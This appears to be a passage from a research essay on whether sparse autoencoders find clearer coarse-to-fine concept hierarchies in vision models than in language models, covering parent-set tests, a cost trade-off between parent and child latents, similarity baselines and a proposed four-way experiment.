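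Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, argue that a tree with one parent per latent is too restrictive for language models, and that latents that fire together can be mistaken for parent and child. Their method compares possible sets of parents for each latent, including the empty set. A set qualifies only if all its members usually fire when the child does, their combined contribution resembles the child's, and the child still adds something the parents lack. They report that the method recovers every parent set in artificial data and gives more reliable graphs than earlier methods on real activations.

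The resemblance test can reject parent-child pairs that fit another definition of hierarchy. It takes the squared difference between the child's contribution and the parents' combined contribution, divides it by the squared size of the child's contribution, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose an animal latent has strength 2, a dog latent has strength 3, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors. The score is 1 − 13/9, or about −0.44, so any positive threshold rejects "animal" as the parent of "dog". If the animal direction were (1, 0, 0) and the dog direction overlapped with it at (0.6, 0.8, 0), the score would rise to about 0.36. Costa and colleagues, however, use matching pursuit to look for perpendicular parents and children, and others treat the overlap that raises this score as a sign of absorption.

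### Why vision might be clearer

The best reason to expect clearer coarse-to-fine structure in vision is that photographs mostly show objects, which people sort into categories and subcategories. A corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal, so a picture of a corgi shows evidence for all three. In a language model, a token's activation also has to carry information about spelling, grammar and what might come next, much of which has no obvious coarse-to-fine order.

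But objects don't always form trees either. In the concept graph from CLIP patches, "military vehicle" has two parents, and many links join parts to wholes. Photographs also vary in lighting, pose and background, which don't follow any classification of objects. In the species experiment, a tree was available and the images showed little except living things, but the early and late latents still differed by only about one rank.

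Two other differences make a hierarchy easier to notice in vision models without making the structure inside the model any clearer. Image collections often come with a taxonomy that researchers can check their latents against, as *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates with ImageNet. A person can also judge a latent from a page of images in seconds, while reading 15 text excerpts takes longer.

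Taxonomies aren't unique to images either. ImageNet's comes from WordNet's English nouns, and O'Neill and colleagues suggest using a thesaurus of astronomy terms to check their latents. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested WordNet families such as fruit (parent of apple, banana and pear) on autoencoders for the small language model Pythia-160m. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's directions matched the parent than the children, and compared this with the order their theory predicts. The theory predicts a negative correlation, and on families they had not used to develop the measure, it was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of siblings didn't reproduce either result.

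This is good evidence that the dictionaries capture something about WordNet's families, but not that single latents match whole branches, which is what Olson and colleagues measured in DINOv2. The evidence also depends on the choice of measure. Zhang and colleagues used a different summary of each family at each layer, and the summary from layer 6 did no better than chance at layer 11.

The pattern had not formed at layer 3, and the matches with ImageNet's tree in DINOv2 also appeared mostly in the later layers. A late layer of a vision encoder should therefore not be compared with an early layer of a language model.

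### Whole inputs favour general latents

The theory behind *HiPACE* also suggests why whole images might yield more general latents than tokens do. Suppose an input contains k members of a family, such as k kinds of fruit, each at strength 1. Each member's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with squared length α², and these parts are perpendicular to the parent and to each other. Zhang and colleagues add up the squared error and a cost λ for each active latent, and compare two dictionaries:

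cost with a latent for each child = λk

cost with only a parent latent = λ + α²k

The parent alone is cheaper when λ is greater than α²k / (k − 1). For λ = 1 and α² = 0.5, the costs are:

| Family members in the input | Child latents | Parent latent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |

With one member, the parent alone is never the best option, whatever the value of λ. A token usually names one thing, so most tokens fall in the first row. A photograph of a fruit bowl or an abstract about several related methods can fall in the third or fourth. If the same trade-off applies to trained autoencoders, whole images and whole texts should favor general latents, while tokens and small image patches should favor specific ones.

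Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data, where the predicted switching point was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 settings. They didn't compare whole inputs with tokens. Real dictionaries can also hold a parent and its children at once, which the comparison of two extremes leaves out. (They use "absorption" for the case where the parent replaces its children, which is nearly the reverse of its usual meaning.)

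Whole inputs can also create false hierarchies. Abstracts about exoplanets often mention telescopes, so a latent for exoplanets could appear to be a child of one for telescopes, just as "cow" can appear to be a child of "field" in whole photographs. Finding more parent-child links in whole inputs would therefore not necessarily mean that more of the links were correct.

### Similarity scores and language inside CLIP

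Several tests on vision models rely on image similarity, whose baseline depends on the model. Grandien and colleagues, for example, measure the similarity between the average images of two sibling latents. For arbitrary pairs of latents in a flat TopK autoencoder, that similarity is 0.61 with CLIP and 0.03 with DINOv2, so a score of 0.65 would be unremarkable for CLIP but extremely high for DINOv2. Text embeddings would have a third baseline. Subtracting the baseline would help, but a gain of 0.1 might still not be comparable across models.

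The similarity between siblings can also be high for the wrong reason, such as a white background shared by the images. For text, similarity depends on the embedding model and may reflect topic in one model and style in another.

CLIP is also a poor representative of vision without language. For example, it groups swimming pools with billiard tables, which share the word "pool". When Grandien and colleagues built concept graphs for both encoders, the graphs for DINOv2, which learned without text, were smaller, but the differences between autoencoder designs stayed much the same. The smaller graphs might mean that captions supply some of the structure found in CLIP, though the two encoders also differ in size and training data. Grandien and colleagues link the smaller graphs to the low similarity between DINOv2's embeddings. They conclude that the difficulty of learning a meaningful hierarchy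 comes mainly from how autoencoders are trained, not from the embeddings. If that also holds for text, the difference between vision and language should be small.

Testing language-model designs on vision models doesn't settle whether coarse-to-fine structure is clearer in vision, either. Li and Ren (2025), in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into groups with different sparsity penalties to reduce absorption. Grandien and colleagues tried this design on images and found no meaningful improvement over a flat autoencoder. The gated design of Muchane and colleagues did well on Gemma, but when Grandien and colleagues tried it on CLIP, it produced child latents that were no more specific than their parents. Both designs may have needed different settings for vision models. Muchane and colleagues report that theirs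 needs the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles between activations, to learn meaningful latents. The causal inner product uses a language model's output vocabulary, which neither CLIP's image encoder nor DINOv2 has.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test has to separate images from text and whole inputs from local parts, which makes four cases:

| | Whole input | Local part |
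|---|---|---|
| Images | CLIP embedding of an image | Image patch in Gemma-4 |
| Text | CLIP embedding of a caption | Text token in Gemma-4 |

CLIP embeds images and captions in the same space. Google's Gemma-4 processes image patches and text tokens in the same layers, and Grandien and colleagues have trained autoencoders on the patches at layer 26 of 35. They would need only the text tokens from that layer to compare vision with language.

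Suppose the average quality of a hierarchy were 0.6 for both whole images and whole captions, and 0.4 for both patches and tokens. Comparing whole images with tokens, as a comparison of the CLIP and Gemma-2-2B results does, would show an advantage of 0.2 for vision. That gap would come entirely from comparing whole inputs with parts of inputs. The claim that coarse-to-fine structure is clearer in vision would have real support if images scored higher than captions and patches scored higher than tokens.

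Both pairs have the same weakness: CLIP and Gemma-4 learned from images and text together. A second set of models should therefore include DINOv2 for images, plus an embedding model and a language model trained only on text. Each case needs several models and several training runs because Gemma and Qwen differed so much.

The autoencoders have to match too. Existing nested dictionaries differ in almost every setting. Grandien and colleagues trained the first three below, and Bussmann and colleagues the last:

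| Input | Numbers per vector | Latents | Active latents | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole image | 768 | 6,144 | 64 | 11% |
| DINOv2, whole image | 768 | 6,144 | 64 | 22% |
| Gemma-4, image patch | 1,536 | 6,144 | 64 | 22% |
| Gemma-2-2B, token | 2,304 | 65,536 | 40 | 30% |

The dictionaries range from 4 to 28 times the length of the input vector. Even the first two rows have very different errors despite identical settings, so equal sparsity doesn't mean equal accuracy. The experiment should keep the ratio of dictionary size to input length fixed, train flat and nested versions at several sparsity levels, and compare the hierarchies both at equal sparsity and at equal error.

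The data should cover the same classes in images and text, such as photographs of animals and passages about them, with equal numbers for each class. The taxonomy should have the same depth and number of branches for both. WordNet could supply, for example, four levels from "animal" down to single breeds. Matching captions to photographs isn't quite enough, because a caption may mention only the dog in a picture that also shows a lawn, a ball and a fence. A taxonomy of abstract subjects, where photographs have no natural advantage, would also be worth adding.

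The same tests should then apply to all four cases. Researchers could use half of the data to pick the latents that best match each class, and take the links between them from the taxonomy. This avoids relying on image similarity, and it avoids the circularity of selecting pairs because they fire together. In the other half, they would measure how often the parent fires when its child does, how often at least one child fires when the parent does, and whether their strengths rise together. Random pairs of latents with the same firing frequencies would give the baseline for each case. A separate search for links without the taxonomy, using the same rule and threshold in every case, would show whether the depth of the hierarchy also differs.

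The left-hand column could come first with little extra work, because Zaigrajew and colleagues have already trained nested-sparsity autoencoders on both CLIP's images and its captions. Building a concept graph from each would give the first comparison of image and text hierarchies that holds the autoencoder and the embedding space fixed.
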